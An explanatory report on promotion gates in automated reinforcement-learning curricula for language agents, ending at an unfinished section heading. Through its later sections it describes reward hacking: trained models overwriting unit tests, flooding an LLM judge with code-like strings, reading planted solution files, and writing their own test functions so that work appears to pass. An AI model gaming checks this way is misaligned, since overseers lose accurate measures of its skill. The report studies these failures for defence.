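# Advancement criteria in automated training curricula and how policies exploit them

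## What is an advancement criterion, and where does it sit in automated training?

An advancement criterion is a rule that uses measured results to decide whether an automated training process moves on. Depending on the system, moving on can mean adding a new task, making the tasks harder, ending one phase of training and starting another, or replacing an agent with an upgraded one. A gate is the point in the process where the rule applies and lets something in or keeps it out. The systems discussed here train language agents, which are large language models working in a loop. The model reads the result of its last action (such as a web page or an error message), picks the next action, and continues until it stops. Training an agent takes far more attempts than people could review, so engineers leave advancement decisions to rules.

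A rule of this kind relies only on numbers. A high score is usually good evidence of a skill, but sometimes a policy meets the criterion without having the skill, which is a false promotion. *Trains but Doesn't Learn* (2026), a benchmark for agents that carry out model-training jobs, describes one version of this, in which the training stage passes but the evaluation fails. Some papers use "gating predicate" or "promotion predicate" for what others call a "promotion gate" or "evolution criterion".

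### How a language agent learns from its attempts

Reinforcement learning improves a model by letting it try things and making the successful tries more likely. Suppose the task is to repair a function that misreads dates written with the day first. The environment consists of the code, a terminal in which the agent can run commands, the starting state with the bug, and a set of tests. The model being trained is the policy. *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models* (Li, Jin et al., 2026) defines a policy as a function from the history so far (observations, actions, rewards) to a probability distribution over the next action. For a language model, that action is mostly text. One complete attempt, from reading the bug report to handing in a patch, is a rollout. A verifier then determines whether the rollout succeeded. Here it is a program that runs the tests and returns 1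 if they pass and 0 if they don't.

Finally, the update changes the model's weights to make the choices in good rollouts more likely. The new policy produces the next batch of rollouts, and the cycle starts again.

In this report, a "verifier" is any program or model that decides whether an attempt succeeded. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026) reserves the word for checkers with soundness guarantees, such as a proof checker, and calls a model that grades answers a "judge". The broader usage is more convenient for discussing gates because a gate takes the verdict as given in both cases.

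A bare 1 or 0 does not settle how strongly to reinforce an attempt, since a success on an easy task means less than a success on a hard one. The update needs a baseline. Older methods train a second network to predict it. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced, dispenses with that network: the policy attempts the same task several times, and the group's average reward serves as the baseline. In the simplest version, which *Max Out GRPO Signal* (2026) uses, the advantage of rollout i in a group of G is

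A_i = r_i − (r_1 + … + r_G) / G

Suppose three of eight rollouts on the date bug pass. The average is 0.375, so each success has an advantage of +0.625 and each failure −0.375, and the update makes the policy more likely to repeat the successes and less likely to repeat the failures. (Standard GRPO also divides by the group's standard deviation.) If all eight pass, the average is 1 and every advantage is 1 − 1 = 0; if all eight fail, every advantage is 0 − 0 = 0. Either way the policy learns nothing from the group, although the eight rollouts take as much compute to generate as any others. Some set-ups add a penalty for drifting from the original model, which can still change the weights but carries no information about the task.

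### Why difficulty has to move

How often a group provides no training signal in this way depends on the solve rate, the share of rollouts that the verifier accepts. If each of eight rollouts succeeds independently with probability p, the chance that the group contains both successes and failures is 1 − p⁸ − (1 − p)⁸.

| Solve rate on the task | Chance of a mixed group of eight |
|---|---|
| 50% | 99.2% |
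| 20% or 80% | 83.2% |
| 5% or 95% | 33.7% |
| 1% or 99% | 7.7% |
| 0% or 100% | 0% |

*ThinkPrior* (Sha, Zhai and Zhao, 2026) shows that dividing by the standard deviation gives every mixed group the same total of squared advantages, whether one rollout succeeded or four did. A task's difficulty therefore affects how often it yields a signal, but not the signal's total size.

Sha and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model on 250 mathematics problems. When they selected problems at random, 38% of the groups in the first ten steps were silent. Ranking the problems beforehand by a smaller model's results cut that to 14%. *What Broke & Why* (Verma, 2026), a practitioner's book about training on a few processors, describes a worse case, a run whose reward stayed at exactly zero for 156 steps because the base model could not do the task even by luck. Verma advises testing the base model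 first and expecting reinforcement learning to help where the model already succeeds on roughly 20% to 80% of attempts.

That band shifts as the model learns. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) simulates 6,000 tasks with groups of eight over 150 steps, and the share of silent groups climbs towards one as more tasks become easy. A fixed set of tasks therefore becomes less useful for training. A curriculum addresses this with a sequence of training tasks chosen to suit the learner's present ability. Partial credit could also ease the problem by allowing wrong answers to receive different scores, but Verma points out that a graded reward offers more ways to gain points without solving anything.

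Choosing what to train on next is itself a decision problem. *Anticipating the Consequences of Curriculum Decisions with Large Language Models* (2026) models it as a second decision process above the ordinary one, in which the state is the current policy, an action is a choice of training tasks, and the goal is the learner's performance after some number of such choices. Nobody can compute that performance in advance, so an advancement criterion substitutes something easy to measure, most often a solve rate. Most problems with advancement criteria start where this measure differs from the goal.

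The stand-in is a rough measure even of useful signal. Sha and colleagues got far fewer silent groups but about the same final accuracy. Verma nearly stopped a healthy run of a 32-billion-parameter model because 70% of its steps showed zero reward, but the model was learning steadily on the remaining steps. However, *DAPO* (2025), an open training system, discards every task whose rollouts all succeed or all fail and keeps sampling until the batch is full. It reports a rise from 42 to 50 points on a competition mathematics test when this filter is added to its other changes.

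### Three kinds of pipeline

In a self-generated curriculum, a model writes the tasks. The proposer (also "challenger" or "curriculum agent") produces a problem, the solver attempts it, and both usually learn from the outcome. The proposer is rewarded for tasks that are neither too easy nor too hard for the solver. *Learning What to Practice* (2026) traces the main line of this work. Absolute Zero generates programming tasks and checks them by running code. R-Zero does something similar for mathematical questions, with a penalty for repetition, and Agent0 adds tools. Agent0's solver trains on majority votes, where the answer most of its attempts agree on counts as correct, so the solver takes part in its own grading.

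Automated environment scaling goes further by generating whole settings, including tools, data, starting states and verifiers. It is attractive because it is cheap. *AutoEnv* (2025) reports a cost of about $4 per environment, with 65 of 100 attempted themes passing every check. Some systems also tie difficulty to the learner. RLVE, for example, moves to harder problems once the success rate at the current difficulty limit passes a threshold. *Environment Evolution for Terminal Agents* (2026) instead makes each generation of environments harder than the last without using any model's rollouts. Of the eighteen difficulty-driven systems that Li and colleagues tabulate, four use success rate or accuracy and five use regret, which is roughly the gap between the learner's result and what a better player could have achieved. For the nine systems whose main aim is variety, the table gives no criterion,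 either because none applies or because the papers don't specify one.

Staged reinforcement learning divides training into phases that engineers define and order before the run starts. The phases may differ in difficulty, as in *A Step Harder, Not a Step Too Far* (2026), which takes a model through five bands of problems. They may also differ in what earns reward, as in *STAGE* (2026), which begins with some of the preferences that a model should satisfy and activates the others one at a time. The gate determines when training moves from one phase to the next.

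These categories overlap. *SPADE* (2026) trains a model to design executable environments for another model to learn in, so it is both a self-generated curriculum and a form of environment scaling.

### The four decisions a gate can make

**Admitting a task.** Before a generated task is used in training, a gate can check that it is well formed, solvable and suitably difficult for the learner. In *ClawEnvKit* (2026), a validator checks each new environment, and the system retries a failed one up to three times before discarding it. DAPO's filter is also an admission rule, applied anew to every batch. The proposer, which generates the tasks, is best placed to exploit admission. If its reward depends on getting tasks admitted, it will learn to generate tasks that pass, which may not be the ones the solver should practise. Even a proposer that isn't trained can cause a milder form of the problem,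 because repeated retries select for flaws the validator misses.

The decision to raise difficulty is based on the solver's own rollouts, so the solver can influence it in either direction. Difficulty rises too early when the verifier accepts solutions it should reject, and stays low when the solver fails tasks it could solve.

**Ending a stage** also depends on evidence from the solver, but the criterion is whether its score has stopped changing rather than whether it is high enough. *A Step Harder, Not a Step Too Far* moves on when two further checks on a fixed set of problems show no real improvement. *STAGE* ends a stage when its reward measurements settle, or at a maximum length if they never do. A plateau means that learning has stalled, which may be because the solver has mastered the stage or because it is stuck. Reaching a time limit is not, on its own, evidence of either.

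**Accepting an upgraded agent or judge.** *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (Ren, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent as a model coupled with a scaffold of prompts, memory, tools and control logic. A system can revise either the model or the scaffold. The simplest gate compares the new version with the old one. In *Towards AGI A Pragmatic Approach Towards Self Evolving Agent* (2026), a modified clone replaces the original if its gain on validation data reaches a set threshold. Verma sets a stricter standard that requires at least 500 test examples kept out of training, the same evaluation script for both models, and a gain larger than random variation could explain. Errors at this gate can carry into later rounds. In *Operon-S1* (2026), a decision controller for biomedical agents, each promoted version becomes the parent whose mistakes supply training examples for the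 next round.

An agent that edits itself deserves the most attention here, since it writes the candidate and may be able to change the code that scores it. Replacing the evaluator has the widest effect, because the replacement then scores every later candidate. Chen and colleagues see the main safety stakes in closed loops that also modify their own evaluators. Such loops are still rare in the literature. Nearly all of the 1,250 papers they surveyed are about improvement that people still audit.

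### Three causes of false promotion

Saying that a policy "exploits" a gate doesn't imply that it intends to. The update strengthens whatever behavior earned reward, including shortcuts. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) defines reward hacking as obtaining high reward through weaknesses in the evaluation process, without accomplishing the task. A policy can fit that definition without having any representation of the evaluation. Some false promotions involve no exploitation.

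The simplest cause is chance. A policy that solves a task half the time will, on average, solve it eight times out of eight in one group out of 256, so frequent enough checks will eventually include such a group. Luck can also build up over a series of upgrades. *Regimes* (2026) describes an improvement loop with a binding held-out gate, which tests candidates on tasks never used for training. It acknowledges that a run of promotions, each within the noise, can leave the final agent no better than an intermediate one. More rollouts reduce this kind of error.

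More samples don't correct a flawed verifier, which is wrong in the same direction every time. *Beyond Reward Hacking* (2026) describes an unusually clear case in robotics. During training, a humanoid's foot-height measure read 61–69% of its target, but the policy never lifted the foot high enough when run without exploration noise (random variation added so that the robot tries new movements). The noise was tipping the foot onto its toe, and more samples would only have measured that effect more precisely.

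Optimisation makes such flaws worse because it searches for ways to exploit them, even when nobody intends it to. In the date example, a patch that recognises the particular dates in the tests earns the same reward of 1 as a real repair. If one rollout in eight produces such a patch and the rest fail, only that rollout is reinforced. The evidence for this effect is observational and fairly broad. *LLMs Gaming Verifiers* (2026) collects reports of trained coding models that overwrite unit tests or delete assertions. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares a weak and a strong grading model as verifiers. On an independent medical benchmark, the policy trained against the weak grader peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450, while the policy trained against the strong grader was still improving at the end. It is harder to say how much reinforcement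 learning itself contributes. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) cites exploit rates of 0.6% for DeepSeek-V3 and 13.9% for R1-Zero, a reinforcement-trained model from the same family, and treats the contrast as suggestive evidence from a single model family.

A bad measure can promote an agent even when the agent hasn't searched for a way to exploit it. In *Sensi* (2026), the second version of a game-playing agent met every threshold in its learning curriculum and recorded its conclusions as facts, but it won no levels, while the first version had won two.

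The remaining cause is deliberate strategy, where the policy behaves as it does because of what passing or failing the gate will bring. *Multi-Level Strategic Classification* (2026) models this with an agent that climbs a ladder of tests and can either improve or game the tests, which takes less effort. Either will get it past a test, but only improvement raises its true qualification. The theory assumes that the agent seeks reward across the whole ladder, which does not automatically hold in language-model training. In the GRPO loop above, each rollout's advantage depends on its own reward and those of the other rollouts in its group, so the update does not directly reward a solver for being promoted or held back. A proposer whose reward depends on the solver's measured solve rate is closer to the theoretical agent, though it too can learn what earns reward without planning.

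Strategic behaviour and the use of a flaw found by ordinary optimisation can look identical, because both can produce the same patch and pass the same tests. Telling them apart requires an experiment that changes the consequences of promotion, keeps the task and the verifier fixed, and checks whether the behaviour changes.

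## How does a success-rate threshold work, and how often does it promote by luck?

*RLVE*, which raises difficulty once the success rate passes a threshold, is a good worked example because its rule is short and its default settings are public. Zeng, Ivison and colleagues (2026) wrote its 400 environments by hand. Each environment has one program that generates problems at any chosen difficulty level and another that checks the answers. In the sorting environment, for instance, the model has to sort a list of numbers without running code. The list has about three numbers at level 0 and about twenty at level 20.

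### The rule, step by step

RLVE keeps a separate difficulty range for each environment, from a lowest level ℓ to a highest level h. Both start at 0. To produce a training problem, the system picks a random environment, then a random level within that environment's range. The policy attempts each problem 16 times.

Only attempts at level h count towards promotion. The system keeps two totals for them, the number of correct attempts (a) and the number of attempts overall (b). It does nothing until b reaches a minimum of eight times the number of attempts per problem, which comes to 128. Then it checks whether

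a / b ≥ 0.9

If the success rate is at least 90%, h rises by one. With exactly 128 attempts, the policy needs 116 successes, since 115 is only 89.8%. The totals for attempts and successes then reset to zero, whether or not h rose.

The reset prevents failures by an earlier, weaker version of the policy from staying in the average and delaying promotion. But each test then ignores earlier results, so a policy that has failed ten tests in a row can still move up by passing one.

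A sliding window limits the range to four levels, and the top level, h, never decreases. When h reaches 6, for example, the lowest level, ℓ, becomes 3, and levels 0 to 2 drop out of training. About a quarter of the problems then come from the newest level and the rest from levels the policy has already passed.

Keeping some older levels in training guards against forgetting. In *Curriculum Learning for Countdown Reasoning in RL Fine-Tuning*, a Stanford student project, Li tested a sampler with little of this protection on Countdown, a puzzle in which the model combines given numbers to reach a target. The sampler favoured puzzles that the policy solved about half the time and gave fully solved ones a sixth of that weight. Final accuracy on the easier, three-number puzzles was 54.9%, compared with 74.2% under ordinary random sampling. This was one run of a small model with 50 test puzzles,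 so the exact size of the gap is unreliable.

A level with a 90% threshold still produces training signal when the policy leaves it. Groups of identical results teach the policy nothing, but with 16 attempts per problem, and every problem equally hard, a policy at 90% fails at least once in 81% of groups.

### What the RLVE experiments tested

Zeng and colleagues kept 50 of the 400 environments out of training and drew 50 problems from each, which gave them a fixed set of 2,500 problems.

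One experiment compared the adaptive rule with three fixed ranges of difficulty by training a 7-billion-parameter model on a single environment, either sorting or multiplication. With levels 0 to 1, the model soon solved everything and the training signal ran out. With levels 0 to 100, few problems were suitably hard at any moment. The test on new problems from the same environment unfairly favored the range from 0 to 20, because it used almost exactly those levels, but the adaptive rule still did about as well or better. It also did better on the held-out environments.

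The second experiment trained four models on 256 environments together. After 400 steps, the highest level was still 0 in some environments and had reached 12 in others. A fixed range of 0 to 20, which covers all of those levels, consistently gave worse results on the held-out problems than the adaptive rule. This is good evidence that one fixed range doesn't suit hundreds of environments, but weaker evidence for the threshold itself, because the fixed range drew over a third of its problems from levels above 12, which no environment had reached under the adaptive rule. A stronger test would compare the threshold with a range that rises on a set schedule.

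RLVE's headline figures come from a different comparison, which started from a 1.5-billion-parameter model that had stopped improving after long reinforcement learning. Training it on all 400 environments added 3.37 percentage points on average across six reasoning benchmarks, while continuing its original training added 0.49 points and used more than three times the computing time. The two runs used different problems as well as different ways of setting difficulty, and Zeng and colleagues found separately that adding environments improves held-out results. The 3.37-point gain is therefore evidence for RLVE as a whole, but it doesn't show how much adaptive difficulty contributed or whether any particular promotion was deserved.

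### An ancestor with two thresholds

Threshold rules are older than language agents. *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand* (Akkaya, Andrychowicz and colleagues, 2019) describes how OpenAI trained a robot hand entirely in simulation. A simulation never matches reality exactly, so the method, automatic domain randomization, varies properties such as friction, gravity and the size of the cube. Each property's range starts as a single value based on measurements of the real robot.

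To find out whether a range can grow, the system sets one property to the edge of its range and draws the others at random. It then counts how many goals the policy reaches before it drops the cube, runs out of time or reaches 50 goals. After 240 results for that edge, it takes the average. An average of 20 or more widens the range by a small step, 10 or less narrows it, and anything in between leaves it unchanged. The system then clears the results and starts again. Like RLVE, it measures performance at the hardest current setting, since an average over the whole range would hide weakness there, but it can also narrow the range, which RLVE cannot do.

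On a simpler task, turning a block, the adaptive policy improved faster in simulation than policies trained on any of four fixed ranges. In tests on a physical hand, which was not part of the training loop, the adaptive policy averaged 13.3 successes in a row over ten trials, compared with 2.7 for a policy trained for the same amount of time on ranges that people had chosen.

### The chance of a lucky pass

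Any threshold on a limited number of attempts will sometimes let through a policy that falls short of it. Take a gate that requires 16 successes in 20 attempts, or 80%, and a policy whose true solve rate is 60%. If the attempts are independent, the chance of exactly k successes is

C(20, k) × 0.6^k × 0.4^(20 − k)

where C(20, k) is the number of ways to choose which k attempts succeed. Adding up the results that pass, from 16 to 20 successes, gives

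3.50% + 1.23% + 0.31% + 0.05% + 0.004% ≈ 5.1%

A 5.1% chance of passing by luck may be acceptable for a single test, but a policy that fails stays at the same level and takes the test again. If its true success rate stays at 60%, its chance of passing at least once in 50 independent tests is 1 − (1 − 0.051)^50, or about 93%. On average, it needs about 20 tries. This happens even if the policy exploits nothing and the verifier makes no mistakes. Picking the best of many saved checkpoints inflates scores in a similar way.

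A larger sample makes promotion by luck much less likely. The table compares the 16-in-20 gate with one that requires 80 in 100, the same percentage. The middle row is the setting used in *TRON* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2026). *TRON* applies RLVE's rule to 520 environments for reasoning about images, but promotes at 80% over only 32 attempts, which means at least 26 successes.

| Gate | True rate 60%: one test | True rate 60%: 50 tests | True rate 70%: one test | True rate 70%: 50 tests |
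|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 of 20 | 5.1% | 93% | 23.8% | over 99.9% |
| 26 of 32 | 0.9% | 37% | 11.3% | 99.8% |
| 80 of 100 | 0.0016% | 0.08% | 1.6% | 56% |

A policy with a 60% success rate almost never passes the 80-in-100 gate by luck. The larger test also runs less often because it takes five times as many attempts, so a thousand attempts allow 50 small tests but only ten large ones. Over those ten tests, even a policy with a 70% success rate has only a 15% chance of passing at least once by luck.

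Attempts in these systems are not independent, although the analysis above assumes they are. RLVE's 128 attempts come from about eight problems with 16 attempts at each, and attempts at the same problem tend to succeed or fail together. If all 128 attempts were independent, a policy with a true success rate of 80%, ten points below RLVE's threshold, would pass 0.09% of tests. But if the policy always solved four-fifths of the problems and never solved the rest, it would pass far more often. Solving seven problems out of eight gives only 87.5%, so it would pass only when it could solve all eight, which has a probability of 0.8^8, or 17%.

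Real policies lie somewhere between these extremes. A standard approximation for the number of independent attempts that a clustered sample is worth is

n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

where n is the total number of attempts, m is the number per problem, and ρ is the correlation between two attempts at the same problem. If ρ were 0.3, RLVE's 128 attempts would be worth about 23. TRON's 32 attempts come from just four problems, and in the all-or-nothing case a policy at 60% would pass 13% of its tests instead of 0.9%. The remedy is more problems, since extra attempts at the same ones add little. Group-based training needs several attempts per problem for its baseline, however, so the gate has to wait longer for its evidence.

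The expected number of false promotions also grows with the number of gates. If a policy had a true success rate of 80% in each of the 400 RLVE environments, one round of tests would produce fewer than one false promotion on average with independent attempts, and about 67 in the all-or-nothing case.

A lucky promotion in RLVE probably does little harm, because most of the problems still come from lower levels and the next promotion requires a 90% success rate on harder problems. This protection depends on how much harder each level is than the last. Yang and colleagues tested a 4-billion-parameter model on their environments before training it, and its average solve rate fell from 72.8% at level 0 to 41.3% at level 9, or about 3.5 points per level. Some environments may not get harder at every step. Where two neighbouring levels are almost equally hard, a policy that has passed one by luck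 has nearly the same chance of passing the next.

### Patience and demotion

A patience rule promotes a policy only after it passes several tests in a row. Under the 16-in-20 gate, a policy with a true success rate of 60% has only a 0.26% chance of passing two given consecutive tests. Requiring two passes in a row lowers its chance of a lucky promotion over 50 tests from 93% to about 11%. A policy with a true rate of 90% passes each test 96% of the time, so the rule delays its promotion by little more than one test on average.

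Those figures again hold only if each test uses separate evidence. *MAESTRO* (Wu, 2025) uses a patience rule to train traffic-light controllers, which aren't language agents but face the same scheduling problem. Difficulty rises by 0.05 when the average score of the last five episodes is at least 5% above a reference value in two consecutive windows. It falls by 0.10 after a single window more than 5% below the reference. Because the windows roll forward, consecutive ones share most of their episodes, so the second pass adds much less evidence than a fresh test would.

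Demotion limits the damage after a bad promotion. Suppose the policy with a 60% success rate passes the 16-in-20 threshold by luck, then solves only half of the problems at the next level. A rule that demotes at 10 or fewer successes out of 20 would have a 59% chance of sending it back after the first test. The promotion and demotion thresholds must be far apart, as they are for the robot hand, or noise would constantly move the difficulty up and down.

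*RLAnything* (2026) applies a lower and an upper accuracy threshold to individual tasks. When the policy's accuracy on a task falls outside this range, a language model rewrites the task to be harder or easier. The system accepts a harder version only if accuracy on it is lower than on the original but still above the lower threshold. A rewrite can also pass this check by chance, because if a task looked easy only after a lucky run, the policy will tend to score lower the next time even if the rewrite made the task no harder.

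Other systems avoid a single pass-or-fail decision. Xu, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *SCALER*, adjust the difficulty d of each environment after every training step:

d ← d + β × (accuracy − target)

Here β sets the size of the adjustment, and d stays between zero and the environment's maximum. Each update uses very little evidence, typically eight attempts at one problem, but a lucky result moves d only slightly, and the next poor result moves it back. The *ZAYA1-8B Technical Report* (2026) describes another approach. It starts each environment at a difficulty where the model passes half the time, then updates that difficulty from a record of successes and failures that gives recent results more weight. Both methods reduce the effect of a single wrong measurement, but neither makes the measurements more accurate.

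### Gates that never open

A controller can also fail to promote a policy that is ready. *Static vs. Adaptive Curriculum Learning for RLOO Fine-Tuning of Language Models*, another Stanford course project, by Asemota, gives an example. It trained a 0.5-billion-parameter model on Countdown, treating three-number puzzles as easy and four-number puzzles as hard. An adaptive controller was supposed to add hard puzzles once a running average of the solve rate on easy ones passed 50%. The solve rate reached about 85%, but the controller never added hard puzzles and no error message appeared, so the policy trained only on easy ones for all 100 steps.

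Asemota does not identify why the control logic failed to advance a policy that had the skill. Slow averaging is an unlikely explanation, because at a steady solve rate of 85% the running average would pass 50% within nine steps, even from zero.

Yet the final model did as well as one trained on a fixed schedule with about half hard puzzles. It solved 38.5% of the hard test puzzles on the first attempt, against 34.6% for the fixed schedule. Those percentages would be consistent with a test of 26 hard puzzles, where the difference is one puzzle. Asemota attributes the result to both kinds of puzzle requiring the same procedure, so that practice on the easy ones carries over. That is plausible for Countdown, but the evidence comes from one small model, two levels of difficulty and a short run. The planned comparison with random sampling crashed before it finished. The project does establish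 that a good final score can hide a broken gate. Asemota recommends logging the difficulty setting and the actual share of hard problems, which would have exposed the fault early in the run.

A threshold can also be impossible to reach, depending on which groups count towards the success rate. Yang and colleagues leave groups whose answers are all correct or all wrong out of the policy update, as DAPO does, but still count them towards promotion. If they counted only mixed groups of eight, no group could score above seven out of eight, or 87.5%, so the policy could never reach a 90% threshold however good it became.

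Faulty problems can have the same effect. Suppose a bug makes 15% of an environment's problems unanswerable. A policy that solves all the others has a true success rate of 85%, and RLVE's gate would still open in about 27% of tests, because all eight problems in a test are quite often sound. The same gate with a sample of a thousand problems would almost never open. A larger sample reduces promotion by luck, but it also lets a modest defect in the environment block promotion permanently.

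Some designs therefore include a rule for moving on when training stalls. Xu and colleagues retire an environment when its difficulty has not risen over the last ten steps, or when the policy has failed every attempt for five steps. The environment goes back into a pool and may return later, when the policy might be able to learn from it. Wu's controller instead raises the difficulty automatically after 15 episodes without a change, even if the policy has shown no evidence of skill. In Wu's experiments, average scores near the end of training were between 157 and 160, while promotion based on score required about 173, so any late increase in difficulty probably came from the 15-episode limit.

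## How can a model pass a threshold without learning the skill?

A larger sample makes a policy less likely to pass a gate by luck, but the gate still counts any answer the verifier accepts. If the verifier in RLVE's sorting environment checked only that the numbers in the answer were in ascending order, a policy that always answered "1, 2, 3" would pass every level without sorting anything.

### How an exploit inflates the success rate

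Most exploits are less reliable than that. Let q be the policy's true solve rate, and let h be the share of its failed attempts that the verifier accepts because of an exploit. The measured success rate is then

q + h(1 − q)

If a policy truly solves 40% of problems and an exploit gets five out of six of its failures counted as successes, its measured success rate is 0.4 + 5/6 × 0.6 = 0.9, which is RLVE's threshold. The first term is the real successes and the second is the failures that get through. On tests of 128 independent attempts each, this policy would pass nearly half the time, while a policy with the same skill but no exploit would practically never pass.

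Solving the formula for h gives the reliability that an exploit needs to reach a 90% threshold.

| True solve rate | Share of failures the exploit must get accepted | Exploits among accepted attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0% | 0% |
| 80% | 50% | 11% |
| 60% | 75% | 33% |
| 40% | 83% | 56% |
| 20% | 88% | 78% |
| 0% | 90% | 100% |

The exploit success rate needed to pass barely rises in the lower half of the table. A policy that passes with a true success rate of 40% needs only a slightly better exploit to pass with no skill at all. An exploit that the verifier accepts nine times in ten at every difficulty can therefore advance a policy through every level. Patience and demotion rules offer little protection, because they use the same inflated success rate.

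The last column matters for learning as well as promotion, because at a true rate of 40%, more than half of the attempts that the update reinforces are exploits. If the exploit eventually works every time, all rollouts in each group get the same reward and the policy stops learning. The curriculum keeps raising the difficulty, but harder tasks no longer restore the training signal.

When the verifier is a majority vote among the solver's own answers, the solver can pass simply by repeating the same wrong answer.

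Inspecting a sample of accepted attempts can reveal the true success rate, but only if the inspector can recognise the exploit. If the measured rate is 90% and 56% of the accepted attempts are exploits, the true rate is 0.9 × 0.44, or about 40%.

### An agent that overwhelmed its judge

*Gaia2* (Froger, Andrews and colleagues, 2026) describes an exploit that appeared during real training. The benchmark tests agents that run errands on a simulated smartphone with email, chats and a calendar. For each task, people wrote a reference list of the changes the agent should make, such as sending a message. A verifier compares the agent's actions with that list. Ordinary code checks details that must match exactly, such as which email the agent answered, and a language model judges whether free text is equivalent to the reference.

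When Froger and colleagues used this verifier as the reward in reinforcement learning, the agent found a weakness in the search tasks. These tasks have only one action to check, the final message containing the answer, so the verdict depended heavily on the language model judge. The agent learned to fill the message with strings that looked like code, which became more complex as training went on. In one example, the agent had to find the contact who shared the most calendar events with the user. The judge accepted a message in which the agent announced a result, followed it with a long series of nested template conditions, and never named anyone.

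The remedy was to add the same check on message style to every task. In follow-up experiments, this check stopped the exploit and prevented further hacking. Froger and colleagues don't report how often the exploit succeeded. But the tangled code contained no information about the calendar, so there is little reason to think a harder search question would have stopped it.

The same work shows how much verifiers can differ even before a policy trains against them. Froger and colleagues labelled 450 attempts by hand and compared two verifiers. The first was a language model alone, and only 53% of the attempts it accepted were correct. This figure and its other published accuracy figures imply that it accepted about a third of the failures. The second combined code with a language model. It accepted less than 1% of the failures, and 99% of the attempts it accepted were correct.

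However, those 450 attempts came from running existing models on the benchmark. They show how often a verifier accepts an ordinary failure, whereas training steers a model towards the unusual failures that the verifier accepts. If h is below 1% on ordinary attempts, it therefore may not stay low after a thousand updates. Froger and colleagues also tested their verifier on altered reference solutions, but they point out that such tests catch only the behaviour that their designers anticipate.

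### Do harder tasks invite more hacking?

The formula treats h as fixed, but h may rise with difficulty. Roth, Samanta and colleagues (2026), in *Hack-Verifiable Environments*, tested whether models take shortcuts more often when a task gets harder. They added a mock file system to a set of text-based games and planted shortcuts in it, including a hidden file with the solution and a bug in the game's source code. Every action passes through this layer, so a program can record with certainty when a model opens the file or uses the bug.

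Roth and colleagues ran five models on three single-player games, each with five difficulty levels. They made Wordle harder by allowing fewer guesses, Tower of Hanoi by adding disks, and the 15-puzzle by shuffling the tiles more at the start. For most models and games, the share of runs with a hack rose steadily with difficulty.

Each combination of model, game and level had only ten runs, so the standard error on any single rate is up to 16 percentage points. The repeated pattern is therefore better evidence than any one curve. Longer games give a model more time to explore the files, which could explain part of the rise in the two puzzles but not the rise in Wordle, where the harder versions allow fewer guesses. The measure also counts any reading of the solution file as a hack, so it reflects how often models try a shortcut, which is not quite the same as h.

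Telling the models not to hack lowered the rate of hacking but didn't bring it to zero. In another experiment, three models played ten games of Wordle in a row and could remember the earlier games. They often needed several games to discover the hidden file, but a model that had used it once almost always used it again.

Together with the formula, these results suggest a loop. After each promotion the tasks are harder, so the policy solves fewer of them as intended and may try more shortcuts. The shortcuts keep the measured success rate high enough to trigger the next promotion.

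The loop could operate even if difficulty had no effect on the policy's tendency to hack. Suppose the exploit always turns 30% of failures into passes. On tasks the policy truly solves 80% of the time, exploits make up 7% of accepted attempts. On tasks it truly solves 20% of the time, they make up 55%. The policy would not advance past these harder tasks at first, because its measured pass rate would be only 44%. But training at that level would continue, and most of the attempts it reinforced would use the exploit. The measured rate could then climb to the threshold with little improvement in the skill.

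Roth and colleagues tested finished models and did not train any, so their results support only the first step of this loop.

### A test in training, without a gate

*SimHack* (Deng, Bie and Ponomareva, 2026) tested another part of the loop by training models with different task orders. Its main set-up uses 992 programming problems with a deliberate loophole. The prompt says that a function called run_tests() will evaluate the solution, but doesn't show the function. The model can write its own version, and passing that version earns the same reward as passing the real tests. As in the formula above, the score therefore combines real successes with failures that pass through the loophole. Because the researchers know the loophole and have the real tests, they can count the two separately.

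Deng and colleagues define the onset of hacking as the first training step at which at least half of the rollouts hack. Finding the onset for each possible task order would take many full training runs, so they built a simulator. For each problem, the simulator tracks the probabilities that the policy will solve it, hack it or do something else. At each step, it draws simulated rollouts from these probabilities, then adjusts the probabilities for all problems, including those outside the current batch. The researchers fitted the adjustments to ten real training runs of a 0.6-billion-parameter model.

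They then compared the predicted and real onset of hacking for eight curricula. Four were baselines: a random order, an order that puts easy problems first, and two that put the problems most prone to hacking first or last. The other four were hand-made orders that the simulator had predicted would delay hacking. In real training, hacking began 96.6% later on average with these four than with the baselines. The delay did not reduce the skill, since the rate of correct solutions without hacking, measured before onset, was also 4.7% higher in relative terms.

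Across the eight curricula, the rank correlation between predicted and real onset was 0.79. A simulator that perfectly separated the four late curricula from the four early ones, but ordered each group at random, would average 0.76. The result is therefore good evidence that the simulator can pick out safer orders, but little evidence of how finely it can rank them. A separate test on eight other training set-ups, which also varied the learning rate and the number of rollouts, gave a correlation of 0.85 and an average error of 11.3% in the predicted median onset.

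The finding closest to the loop is that hacking set in earlier when easy problems came first than with many of the alternative orders. Deng and colleagues suggest that this order groups the hard problems late in training, when correct solutions are rare and offer little competition to hacks the policy has already found. The calculation with an exploit that rescues 30% of failures shows the same effect.

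But the researchers fixed the order before training began, ranking the problems by how often the untrained policy solved them. Hacked scores could not bring harder problems forward, so the experiment tests the effect of difficulty order but not of promotion. A full test would train the same policy on the same flawed tasks, once with a success threshold and once with a fixed schedule that raises difficulty at a similar pace. If the loop exists, hacking should start earlier or spread further with the threshold. The experiments by Roth and by Deng and their colleagues did not use a threshold to control advancement, so the complete loop is a plausible inference from their evidence.

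Deng and colleagues also found that increasing the number of rollouts per problem could make hacking start earlier. If an exploit appears in 1% of rollouts, a group of 16 has a 15% chance of containing at least one, and a group of 64 has a 47% chance. Extra attempts at the same problem also add little evidence for a promotion decision.

Hacking can also spread from one problem to another. In a second set-up, the model could see a few example tests and earn full reward by passing only those. The simulator ranked problems by how strongly a hack on each one increased hacking elsewhere. The top-ranked problem was about colouring a grid, and the sampled program returned memorised answers for three grid sizes and zero for everything else. Such blatant hard-coding was at first much rarer than ordinary wrong programs that happened to pass the examples, but it came to dominate training. The habit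 of memorising answers carries over to other problems, even though the answers themselves are useless there. A policy could therefore start a new difficulty level already inclined to hack it.

### What laboratories have seen in training

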